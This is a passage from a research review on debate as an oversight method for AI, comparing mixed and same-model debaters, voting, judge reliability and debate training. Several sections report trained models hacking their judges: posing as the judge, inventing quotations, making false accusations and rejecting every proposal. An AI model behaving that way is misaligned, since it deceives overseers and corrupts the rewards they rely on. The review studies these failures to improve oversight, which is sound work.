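The effect of prompts is also hard to predict. The simpler prompt that helped the Qwen judge lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because the gpt-oss judge began to return verdicts that the software couldn't read. A gain measured with one prompt and one judge may not hold if either changes.

A program could check the answers to all the tasks, so the researchers could grade the judge. Errors in the answer key can still make debate look harmful. In earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, the judge's false-positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an automated review found quality issues in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. In one of their examples, both debaters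 wrote a reasonable program and the judge accepted it, but the test required a list with one item fewer than the instructions implied.

They excluded mathematics problems graded by the final answer for a related reason. In pilot debates, models often reached the right number through reasoning that made no sense, even on olympiad problems published only months earlier. A critic could then correctly object to the reasoning behind an answer that was graded as correct. Research plans and experimental designs, where people most want debate, have no answer key, and the study provides no direct evidence about them.

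The proposer and critic were copies of the same model in every pairing, so the experiment varied the gap between the debaters and the judge but not the gap between the two debaters. Young's formula, which assumes a perfect judge, predicts no advantage from debate between two copies. With judges that make mistakes, debate between copies produced gains of 14 to 16 points, except for a gain of 7 points for one pairing under the simpler prompt. This fits the older theory that debate helps the judge check answers.

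The copies also caught more of each other's sincere mistakes than one might expect. According to the published counts, the critic rejected about 78% of the proposer's wrong answers in the Gemini pairing and 73% in the large Qwen pairing. In these cases, the model recognised on review an error it had just made. But the Opus and gpt-oss critics caught only about half. When critics endorsed a wrong answer, the reviewer found that in at least 85% of cases they had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within it. A copy may be especially prone to this, because the framing that misled the proposer is likely to seem natural to the critic too.

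## Experiments that mix different models

A critic from another developer seems better than a copy if a copy tends to share the original's mistaken framing, and the overlap formula also predicts a larger benefit from different models. A direct test would keep the judge, the questions and the first debater fixed, and vary only whether the opponent is a copy of the first debater or a different model of equal strength. If using different models helps, the judge should do better with the different model, and the gain should grow as the two models' relevant knowledge overlaps less.

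### Judged exchanges between different models

The collaborative debates of Chen and colleagues come close to this design. Their judge scored higher when GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1 70B than when it debated a copy of itself. But Llama may be the better debater, so a fair comparison would also need a debate between two copies of Llama. Both pairs that Jiang and colleagues tested combined different models, so their experiments lack a same-model debate for comparison.

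In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models comment once on each other's answers and a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, makes the final decision. Gemma's decisions were more accurate than a single model's answers in 20 of 21 settings. They also beat a single model that had reflected on its own answer in 20 of 21 settings. The two debaters' own revised answers both beat self-reflection in only 9 settings, so some of the advantage over self-reflection may come from what the larger judge knows. The result supports adding a second model and a larger judge, but doesn't show whether a copy of the first model would have worked as well as a different model.

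### Why discussion is indirect evidence

Most of the evidence on mixed teams comes from multi-agent discussion, in which a majority vote usually takes the place of a judge.

This can make mixing models look worse than it would in a debate. If only one of three models finds the right answer, it has to persuade at least one of the others to win the vote. In a debate, it would only have to persuade the judge, who hasn't already chosen an answer.

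Voting can also make mixing models look better. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of questions and their errors are unrelated. At least two of them will be right on 78.4% of questions, so a majority vote beats any single model even without debate. That gain comes from having different models and isn't evidence that they benefit from arguing.

### Two theories of discussion

The theories of discussion by Choi and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, lead to different conclusions because they start from different assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* presents these assumptions side by side.

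Choi and colleagues treat a model's belief as a tally of evidence for each possible answer. Suppose three copies of a model each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer with probability 0.6. Each copy then reads the other two copies' answers and adds 1 to an answer's tally each time it reads that answer.

| Answers the copy reads | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
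|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.36 | 5/7, or 0.714 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.48 | 4/7, or 0.571 |
| Both wrong | 0.16 | 3/7, or 0.429 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6, the same as the copy's starting belief. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. Discussion can move the copies towards the truth or away from it, but the average change is zero. If the copies' first answers are independent, a vote over them would be right 64.8% of the time with no discussion.

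The theorem applies when a model's belief equals the average belief of the models it reads. Mixed teams generally break this condition, but that alone doesn't make the team better. Suppose three different models start with beliefs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in the right answer, each with a tally that totals 5. After one round, their expected beliefs are 0.77, 0.60 and 0.43. The weakest model has gained exactly what the strongest has lost, and the team's average is still 0.6. The average rises if the best model is also the hardest to sway. With a tally totalling 20, its expected belief falls only to 0.86, and the team's average rises to 0.63. (These mixed cases extend the published theorem and are not part of it.)

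In the theory of Hu and colleagues, an answer is a clue to a hidden concept, and some clues are stronger than others. Suppose a word problem has a right reading and a wrong one, and a model gives the right reading a probability of 0.4. In the first round, one member writes an argument that would appear with probability 0.30 if the right reading were true and 0.02 if the wrong one were. The other two write ordinary answers that would each appear with probability 0.2 under the right reading and 0.4 under the wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the two readings get these weights:

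right: 0.4 × 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0048

wrong: 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.00192

The model's belief in the right reading rises to 0.0048 / 0.00672, or 0.71, although a majority vote would have gone 2 to 1 against it. In the tally model, one right answer and two wrong ones would have lowered a belief of 0.4, based on five units of evidence, to 3/8, or 0.375.

The two theories therefore differ on whether the content of an answer matters or only the number of members who give it. Hu and colleagues' theory also requires a "correct seed", meaning that at least one first-round answer fits the true concept better than any other concept. If every member starts from the same misconception, debate has no correct answer to amplify.

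They also assume that, given the concept, each response is independent of the question and of the earlier discussion. Copies of one model can easily violate the spirit of this assumption. In the example, each wrong answer halves the odds of the right reading. If the two wrong answers came from copies that shared a flaw, the second would add no evidence, but the calculation would halve the odds again.

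This is a reason to mix models, because different models are more likely to supply a correct seed and to make independent errors. But the reasoning holds only if members can recognise a strong clue, which a judge in a debate may be unable to do.

### Mixed teams and teams of copies

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested discussion on logic puzzles. Each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Three models each propose a role for every character, then discuss the characters one at a time and revise their answers. A majority vote decides each role, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 breaks ties.

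Wu and colleagues report that their best team, which combined Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, made "modest but consistent gains" over three copies of GPT-5 nano. They conclude that a team's strongest member limits its performance and that diversity can't make up for a lack of strong models.

The evidence that diversity helps is weaker than the evidence that strength matters. GPT-5 nano was the only strong model tested as a team of copies. If Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 mini was better than GPT-5 nano at these puzzles, the mixed team may have won because it had better members. A mixed team may also split three ways more often, which would send more decisions to GPT-5.

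Their record of which models changed position is more informative about debate. When Gemini 2.5 Flash started on the side of a wrong majority, it ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 30.0% of the time, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, used in one of the teams, did so only 3.6% of the time. A good argument from a different model doesn't help a model that can't recognise it, and the same is true of a judge.

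Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared mixed and single-model teams more systematically, using open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested three procedures. In open exchange, models read one another's answers and revise their own. In a variant of this, each model must also use a different method of reasoning. In the adversarial procedure, one model defends a position and another must oppose it. The table gives average accuracy (%) on three text benchmarks and three with images.

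| Material and procedure | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, open exchange | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Text, assigned methods | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Text, adversarial | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Images, open exchange | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Images, assigned methods | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| Images, adversarial | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

The mixed team beat the best single-model team in only one of the six comparisons, the one that used the adversarial procedure. That procedure is the closest to debate, and Wu and colleagues list it among the methods in which a designated judge picks the most convincing argument.

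But the exception may not be real. In the main results of Li and colleagues, a team made only of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.8, 26.4 and 64.2 on the same three image benchmarks with the same procedure, an average of 49.5 against the mixed team's 49.6. The paper doesn't explain why its comparison gives 46.0 as the best single-model score. A single InternVL3-8B that answered directly averaged 60.4 on these benchmarks, much higher than the mixed team.

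Mixing looks better for someone who doesn't know which model is best, a benefit that Young's Δ leaves out. With open exchange, the three single-model teams average about 69% on the text benchmarks and about 50% on the image benchmarks, while the mixed teams reached 72.9% and 61.9%. The mixed image team scored only slightly below the best single-model team, even though it included LLaVA-Next-7B, which averaged only about 26% when answering the image questions directly.

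Li and colleagues also read 100 discussions that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the members had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, a member had given the right answer, but the final step failed to select it. A good judge might have chosen the right answer in those 17, but the 65 would have given it little basis for doing so.

### Mixed teams and independent votes

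A team of different models can beat its best member either because the models argue well or because voting cancels some of their errors. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) separated these explanations with a control for every team. Three different models discussed each question for three rounds, producing nine answers. In the control, the same three models gave nine independent answers in total, and a majority vote decided the final answer.

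The main comparison tested 80 teams on 100 questions from each of four tasks: arithmetic, school mathematics, academic knowledge and common sense. The models were small by current standards, with at most 109 billion parameters. The researchers also built teams in which one model appeared twice.

| Team | Number of teams | After discussion | Independent vote | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
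| Three different models | 80 | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.04 |
| Two models, stronger one twice | 15 | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.68 |
| Two models, weaker one twice | 15 | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.63 |
| Four models, strongest one twice | 20 | 91.9% | 91.8% | +0.04 |
| Four models, weakest one twice | 20 | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.56 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The three-model teams also lost about 1 point on a second set of questions. Discussion did relatively better in teams with more models, but those teams were also larger and more accurate, so the table can't show that diversity caused the improvement.

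Mixing models clearly helped, but the benefit didn't depend on discussion. In 19 combinations of team and task, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points after discussion, with an average gain of 13.5 points. When the same models voted independently, the average gain was 16.4 points, even though Ferreira and colleagues had chosen cases in which discussion did well.

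Teams of stronger models were much more accurate, averaging 93.7% for three strong models, 87.0% for three middling ones, and 75.6% for three weak ones. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that accuracy follows strength rather than diversity. The ranking supports the claim about strength better than the claim about diversity, because every team consisted of three different models and the ranking doesn't show how much their errors overlapped.

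Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. This may be because when two copies agree on a wrong answer, the third probably has the same misconception, whereas the third model in a mixed team has a better chance of knowing the right answer. One correct starting answer should help a debate in this way, but the independent votes still did at least as well overall.

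Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after members read one another's answers once, then stayed level through five rounds. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that almost all of the critic's effect came from its first message.

### Different names and different errors

Combining different models may help little, because they often share mistakes. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with panels of model judges, each with at most 14 billion parameters. The judges decided whether solutions to mathematics, science and general-reasoning problems were correct. They also received the reference answer, which makes their task easier than a debate judge's.

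Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible juries of three from the five most accurate judges. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury 89.61%. If that jury's three members had made unrelated errors, a majority would have been right about 96.8% of the time. The researchers say the juries gained so little because the top judges "share most mistakes".

They express the effect of shared errors with a formula for the variance of a panel's average error. If K judges each make an error with probability ε and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance is

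ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

Averaging three judges cuts the variance to a third of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but doesn't reduce it at all if their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

However, the juries could have been more diverse. The five top judges came from only two families, three from Phi-4 and two from Qwen 3, so every jury included at least two models from the same family. Faults in the scoring program could also produce errors that all the judges appear to share.

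Laddha and colleagues also let judges discuss their verdicts. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04% accuracy, slightly below the 87.81% the model achieved alone. The best team of different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member, which was apparently Qwen3-4B again because the gap implies the same 87.81%. In this comparison, mixing models made discussion worse, probably because the partners were weaker. The researchers suggest that a bare verdict of right or wrong gives models little to discuss, and that a confident wrong verdict can persuade a model that had been correct.

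One model can also make different errors on different attempts. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, single models averaged 69.9% on academic questions, and a vote over nine answers from the same model raised this to 76.8%. A developer can therefore get some variety from a single model. Varying the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, across the nine answers added nothing further.

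Ferreira and colleagues also compared the gain from discussion with a geometric measure of how much the roles differed. They gave three copies of a model different roles, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and found the vector that represents each role's description inside the model. Their measure is the determinant of the matrix of cosines between the three vectors, which is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if two of them coincide. For two vectors at an angle θ, the determinant is sin²θ.

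One study tested 11 teams of copies of each of 23 models, with roles ranging from the most similar to the most different. The most similar roles lowered accuracy on academic questions by 4.2 points compared with no roles, and the most different roles recovered 2.9 of those points. But the degree of difference between roles was almost unrelated to how often the copies disagreed in their first answers.

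This doesn't test Young's formula, because assigning a role to a model gives it no new knowledge. But it shows that representations can be far apart without leading to different errors, so a researcher who finds a wide angle between two models' representations should still check which questions each model gets wrong.

### Different information

A model can also contribute if it has seen something the other hasn't. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* suggests this may matter more than the choice of models. The study used 50 opinion questions and three kinds of team: copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, and GPT-5.6 Terra with two models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

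In discussions between two members, mixed pairs argued more than pairs of copies. When told to challenge each other, members of mixed pairs reported leaning towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies. But they changed their chosen option in only 4.8% of turns, compared with 4.1% for copies and 5.2% for different models from the same family.

When members did concede a point, they often changed their answer too. Members who said they strongly agreed with a peer's objection switched options in all 35 cases in the two single-family groups and in 11 of the 20 mixed cases. In one example, a model's reasoning had left out how people ordinarily understand the survey question, and the model switched because its partner pointed this out.

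The paper argues that such omissions are rare when every member works from the same prompt, and recommends giving members different documents, tools or surroundings. It leaves a direct test to future work. The questions also had no right answers, so the study can't show whether the members should have changed their minds more often.

The recommendation fits the earlier experiments with hidden texts, although in those experiments only the judge lacked information. A researcher could test what happens when the debaters have different information by giving each one half of the story and asking questions that need both halves. Using two copies of one model would separate the effect of different information from the effect of different models.

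### What a fair test would compare

Suppose a researcher tests a strong model A and a weaker model B on the same questions, using the same judge for every debate. The results below are invented.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate between two copies of B | 74% |
| Model A alone | 78% |
| Debate between two copies of A | 80% |
| Debate between A and B | 82% |
| Vote over independent answers from A and B, with equal computation | 83% |

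Mixing A and B seems to add 8 points compared with two copies of B, but most of that gain comes from replacing one copy of B with A, the stronger model. Compared with two copies of A, mixing adds 2 points, and the vote does better than the mixed debate. A developer who cared only about accuracy would choose the vote, but one who distrusts both models might still prefer debate, because a vote gives no protection when the models agree on a wrong answer.

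The researcher should use a separate set of questions to choose the better of the two models as the single-model baseline. Otherwise, the baseline benefits from hindsight, because the researcher chooses the model after seeing which one did best on the test.

Whether two methods use equal computation depends on which tokens are counted. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, discussion and voting generated almost the same amount of text, but discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models kept rereading one another's answers. Long discussions also exceeded some models' context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Those models then returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. In one comparison between discussion and voting with copies, this fault made discussion look 1.84 points worse, but the difference shrank to 0.06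 points with larger windows.

To test the overlap formula, a researcher would need many pairs of models that are similar in strength but differ in overlap. The researcher could rank the pairs before the debates with CAPA or another measure of shared errors, then check whether the judge's gain rises as overlap falls. In training experiments, using a frozen critic from another developer further complicates the comparison, because that critic has different knowledge from a self-play critic and also doesn't learn during training.

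In the discussion experiments with known answers, one model could have produced the right answer alone, so these experiments don't test the combined outputs that make Δ positive. A researcher could test these outputs with documents like the consent form, having specialists grade the medicine and the law separately and checking whether debate produces a better form than the best one either model can write alone.

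## What happens when the judge makes mistakes

Training uses the judge's verdicts as rewards, so it rewards a model for any wrong answer the judge accepts. If the judge tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common.

The harm can stay hidden for a while. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of ordinary wrong ones, but 95% of wrong answers that falsely claim an expert has checked them. At first, the model makes this claim in 2% of its answers. In each round of training, the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

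| Rounds of training | Right answers | Ordinary wrong answers | Wrong answers with the false claim | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| 20 | 91.1% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 90.4% |
| 60 | 53.9% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 11.9% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 94.4% |

Accuracy rises to about 96% and then collapses, while the judge's approval keeps rising. Answers with the false claim eventually replace right answers because the judge accepts them slightly more often. A critic could prevent this without making the judge reliable. If its objections lowered acceptance to 80% for right answers and 50% for answers with the false claim, right answers would keep becoming more common. But a critic rewarded for rejections can also learn to mislead the judge. If it persuaded the judge to reject every answer, the proposer would have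 nothing to learn from.

### One model in both roles

Kenton and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with and without a critic on mathematics problems similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

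In the debate runs, one model was both proposer and critic, with the same weights but a different prompt for each role. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic criticised it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Each role had its own reasoning, which neither the other role nor the judge could read. About half of each training batch trained the model to propose solutions, and the rest trained it to criticise them.

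Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60% of the way through. The model also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

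With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other tricks. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over a problem's wording, which rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. The critic often admitted that a solution was right early in training but rarely did by the end, even when its prompt told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions.

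Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the true answers were used as the reward. The judge's Matthews correlation with the truth also stayed stable much longer in the debate runs.

Because the debaters shared their weights, the gain can't have come from combining different knowledge. The critic took a second look at the problem, with the opposite incentive. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why the peak was higher, but they suspect that a more reliable judge let the model keep learning mathematics for longer before it started learning to persuade the judge instead. The experiment also can't rule out that practice at finding errors made the model a better solver.

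The 2-point difference in peak accuracy comes from comparing four debate runs with three runs without a critic, and the 77.3% figure comes from a single run. The authors calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Slower training could explain some of the judge's stability. To keep training stable with two roles, the researchers cut the learning rate in the debate runs to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. The proposer therefore had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge. A longer run without a critic, at the same lower rate, would show how much of the judge's stability came from the critic.

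Tricks for fooling the judge also seem to carry over between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A model rewarded by the judge earned nearly as much on held-out problems as on its training problems, but the gap was much larger when the reward came from the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every problem, whereas the mathematics differs. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could worsen a model's behaviour on many others.

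### A weaker judge and one more speech

A judge that can't solve the problems itself should depend more on the debate. To test this, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model then learned to fool the judge very quickly. A critique slowed this down, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary judge did with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

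The weakened judge began with a lower Matthews correlation than the ordinary one. But with a rebuttal, its reliability declined about as fast as the ordinary judge's did with only a critique. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start.

The arguments behind this improvement were often bad. When the critic had the last word, it made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the weakened judge often believed the critic. When the proposer could reply, it wrote in capital letters and made accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both sides. The rebuttal may have helped mainly by letting the proposer deny a false charge.

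The researchers also prompted the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, presumably because solving a problem is an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. With the weakened judge, they also prompted the critic to mislead. This critic kept inventing errors throughout training and made the judge's verdicts worse, although the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same. The researchers say that a prompt is a mild test. A model that had learned deceptive aims during earlier training might not give them up as easily.

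### Keeping the critic in check

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer messages. Kenton and colleagues now expect debate training to result in judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the players. Their word limits prevented it, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

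In preliminary runs, the researchers also tried frozen critics, called through an API. These did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. A frozen critic doesn't share the proposer's weights, so its knowledge can differ from the proposer's, but that didn't produce a gain here. The proposer may have learned to write answers that a fixed critic couldn't fault. These runs don't show how much a different model would help if it were trained too.

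Two methods without a critic also failed. The model learned to fool the judge even faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

Another experiment suggests one reason debate did not reach the 77.3% that true answers made possible. The researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to label solutions right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. Debate is supposed to help when the critic can classify answers better than the judge, as Elasky and colleagues found, but the critic still has to convince the judge.

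The scoring rule may have made this harder, because the judge ruled only on the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is flawed. A judge who accepted the critic's objection to one step might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong. In theory, debate spares the judge from solving the whole problem by narrowing the dispute to one step.

### A critic that wins by attacking everything

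*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed and criticised solutions to the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. One judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and another was the Qwen model itself. The critic replied once in the shorter format, while the longer one also let the proposer answer the critique and the critic reply again.

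The proposals became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, the final accuracy of both debate formats was between that of training without a critic and that of training on the true answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods hardly differed, because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

But in the longer format, the critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposal in its first message, then called it incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge began to reject many more correct proposals. The Qwen judge also began to reject more of them, but the change was slower and smaller.

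Proposals kept improving while the verdicts got worse, probably because training compared each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. The model debated every problem eight times, and training subtracted the average reward of the eight proposals from each proposal's reward. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that right proposals win only 20% of the time and wrong ones 10%. If four of the eight are right, the average is 15%. On average, right proposals then score 5 points above it and wrong ones 5 points below, so training still favours right answers. That would change only if the critic defeated right and wrong proposals equally often.

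By this reasoning, judge accuracy and proposal accuracy can diverge. Wells and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants only good proposals might tolerate a dishonest critic. That seems risky when nobody knows the true answers, because the developer couldn't check whether correct proposals still had an advantage. The researchers also warn against relying too much on the improvement in accuracy, because their plots show a single random seed and they put more effort into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

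They blame the critic's behaviour on two rules: it gained only from rejections, and it had the last word. DeepMind's main protocol had both rules too, yet its judge stayed reliable for much longer, so the rules alone can't explain the behaviour. Message length may have made the difference. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per message, whereas DeepMind's was limited to 150 words and dominated the debate when that limit was removed.

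Kenton and colleagues emphasise other differences. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. DeepMind's problems were harder, and its researchers updated all of the model's weights. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Wells and colleagues propose penalising critiques that the proposer can show are spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or just lead the critic to subtler tricks.

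### Selecting answers instead of training a model

Training runs are expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues imitated their effect with best-of-n selection in *Debate With Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). In this method, a model writes n answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. A larger n selects more strongly for answers that the judge scores highly, much as longer training does.

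The researchers first collected 50 answers to each question and ranked them by the judge's score. If r is an answer's rank, with 50 the best, the probability that best-of-n selects it is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws beats this answer, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. The top answer's chance of being selected is 2% when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. A single pool of answers is therefore enough to estimate results at many levels of pressure.

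For debate, they also collected 50 critiques of each answer and could select the ones that lowered its score the most. Suppose three critiques leave a right answer with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and a wrong answer with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With a randomly chosen critique, both answers score 0.6 on average. If the critic always finds the strongest objection, the right answer scores 0.5 and the wrong one 0.1, so the right answer wins. A better critic can therefore improve the choice of answer in principle.

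The experiments covered 28 questions on programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters, and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge in the main experiments. Selecting answers by the judge's score alone eventually lowered accuracy on programming and proofs, which shows that judge hacking can happen without any training. A prompted critic reduced the problem. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but lowered it on proofs. Giving the proposer extra thinking tokens worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles, but better on proofs.

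Selecting stronger critiques made no clear difference. This appears to conflict with the DeepMind result, in which a critic that didn't learn was no help. The difference in method may explain the conflict. Best-of-n only selects among answers the original model would have written anyway, and does so separately for each question. Training can teach the proposer a new trick that it then uses on every question, so a critic that doesn't learn falls behind.

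Gould and colleagues consider their result inconclusive. Each question needed about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which cost around $500, so they used a small sample that could have missed a modest benefit. They also turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning, so the critics searched for flaws in full view of the judge. The critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which probably made the judge doubt the real one.

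### An earlier success with hidden stories

The first clear success in training debaters came in 2024, in a setting that gave them less room to fool the judge. An earlier attempt at Anthropic, which Radhakrishnan described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had not significantly increased judge accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Their method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of speeches, one better and one worse, instead of updating it with rewards as it debates.

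Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the project, one of the researchers said none of the consultancy baselines showed the same improvement.

Several features of that experiment protected the judge. Debaters could use verified quotations from the story, which gave the judge some evidence that no debater could fake. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned for the task, while the judges in the 2026 training experiments were not fine-tuned for judging. The debaters also argued for assigned answers, so the study could measure only whether the judge chose better. The 2026 experiments measure whether training leads a model to propose better answers.

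### Human judges and what they already believe

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for human judges, who can also make systematic mistakes. *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that researchers there and at Anthropic have both identified these mistakes as a weak point of debate.

Such errors can come from what a judge believes before the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, examines this with ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s only explored the idea, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the judges began with a true general belief and half with a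 false one.

Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate or consultancy, and chose again. In one version, the second choice concerned a related statement that the debaters had not discussed.

| What human judges read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

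Only the first change is statistically significant. It is good evidence that debate moved people in the right direction, but weaker evidence that it made them reliable. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. By a rough calculation, with groups of that size, the 57.6% after debate is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group also happened to start lower, so it had more room to improve.

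Judges tended to be right more often when they were more confident. Across the participants who read a debate, including some who went on to discuss it with others, 61.3% of judgments were correct. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of all judgments. A developer who used only these confident judgments as rewards would have more accurate rewards but far fewer of them.

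For model judges, Carro and colleagues created the beliefs with a prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 responded in opposite ways to debate and consultancy.

| Belief in the prompt | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11% | 21% |

Debate moved the judge slightly further towards its initial belief, and consultancy moved it away. This may be because a judge that hears both sides can always find an argument for its existing view, while one that hears only a consultant who disagrees with it cannot. Neither method had a significant effect when averaged over both groups.

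Other models did better with debate. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, and from 3.5% to 20.2% when the prompt contained a false belief. GPT-4o improved from 53.8% to 60.9%. GPT-5.2 improved significantly when its prompt contained no belief, but not when it contained one.

The models got their beliefs from a prompt, which told them to answer from an assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction. The models also probably knew many of the facts from training, while the people didn't. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies missing information, and less well when it has to overturn a belief. If so, the difference between people and models in this study may be due less to how they judge than to what they already knew.

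### Rhetoric aimed at human biases

Debaters can also influence people through how they present the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 68 debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story.

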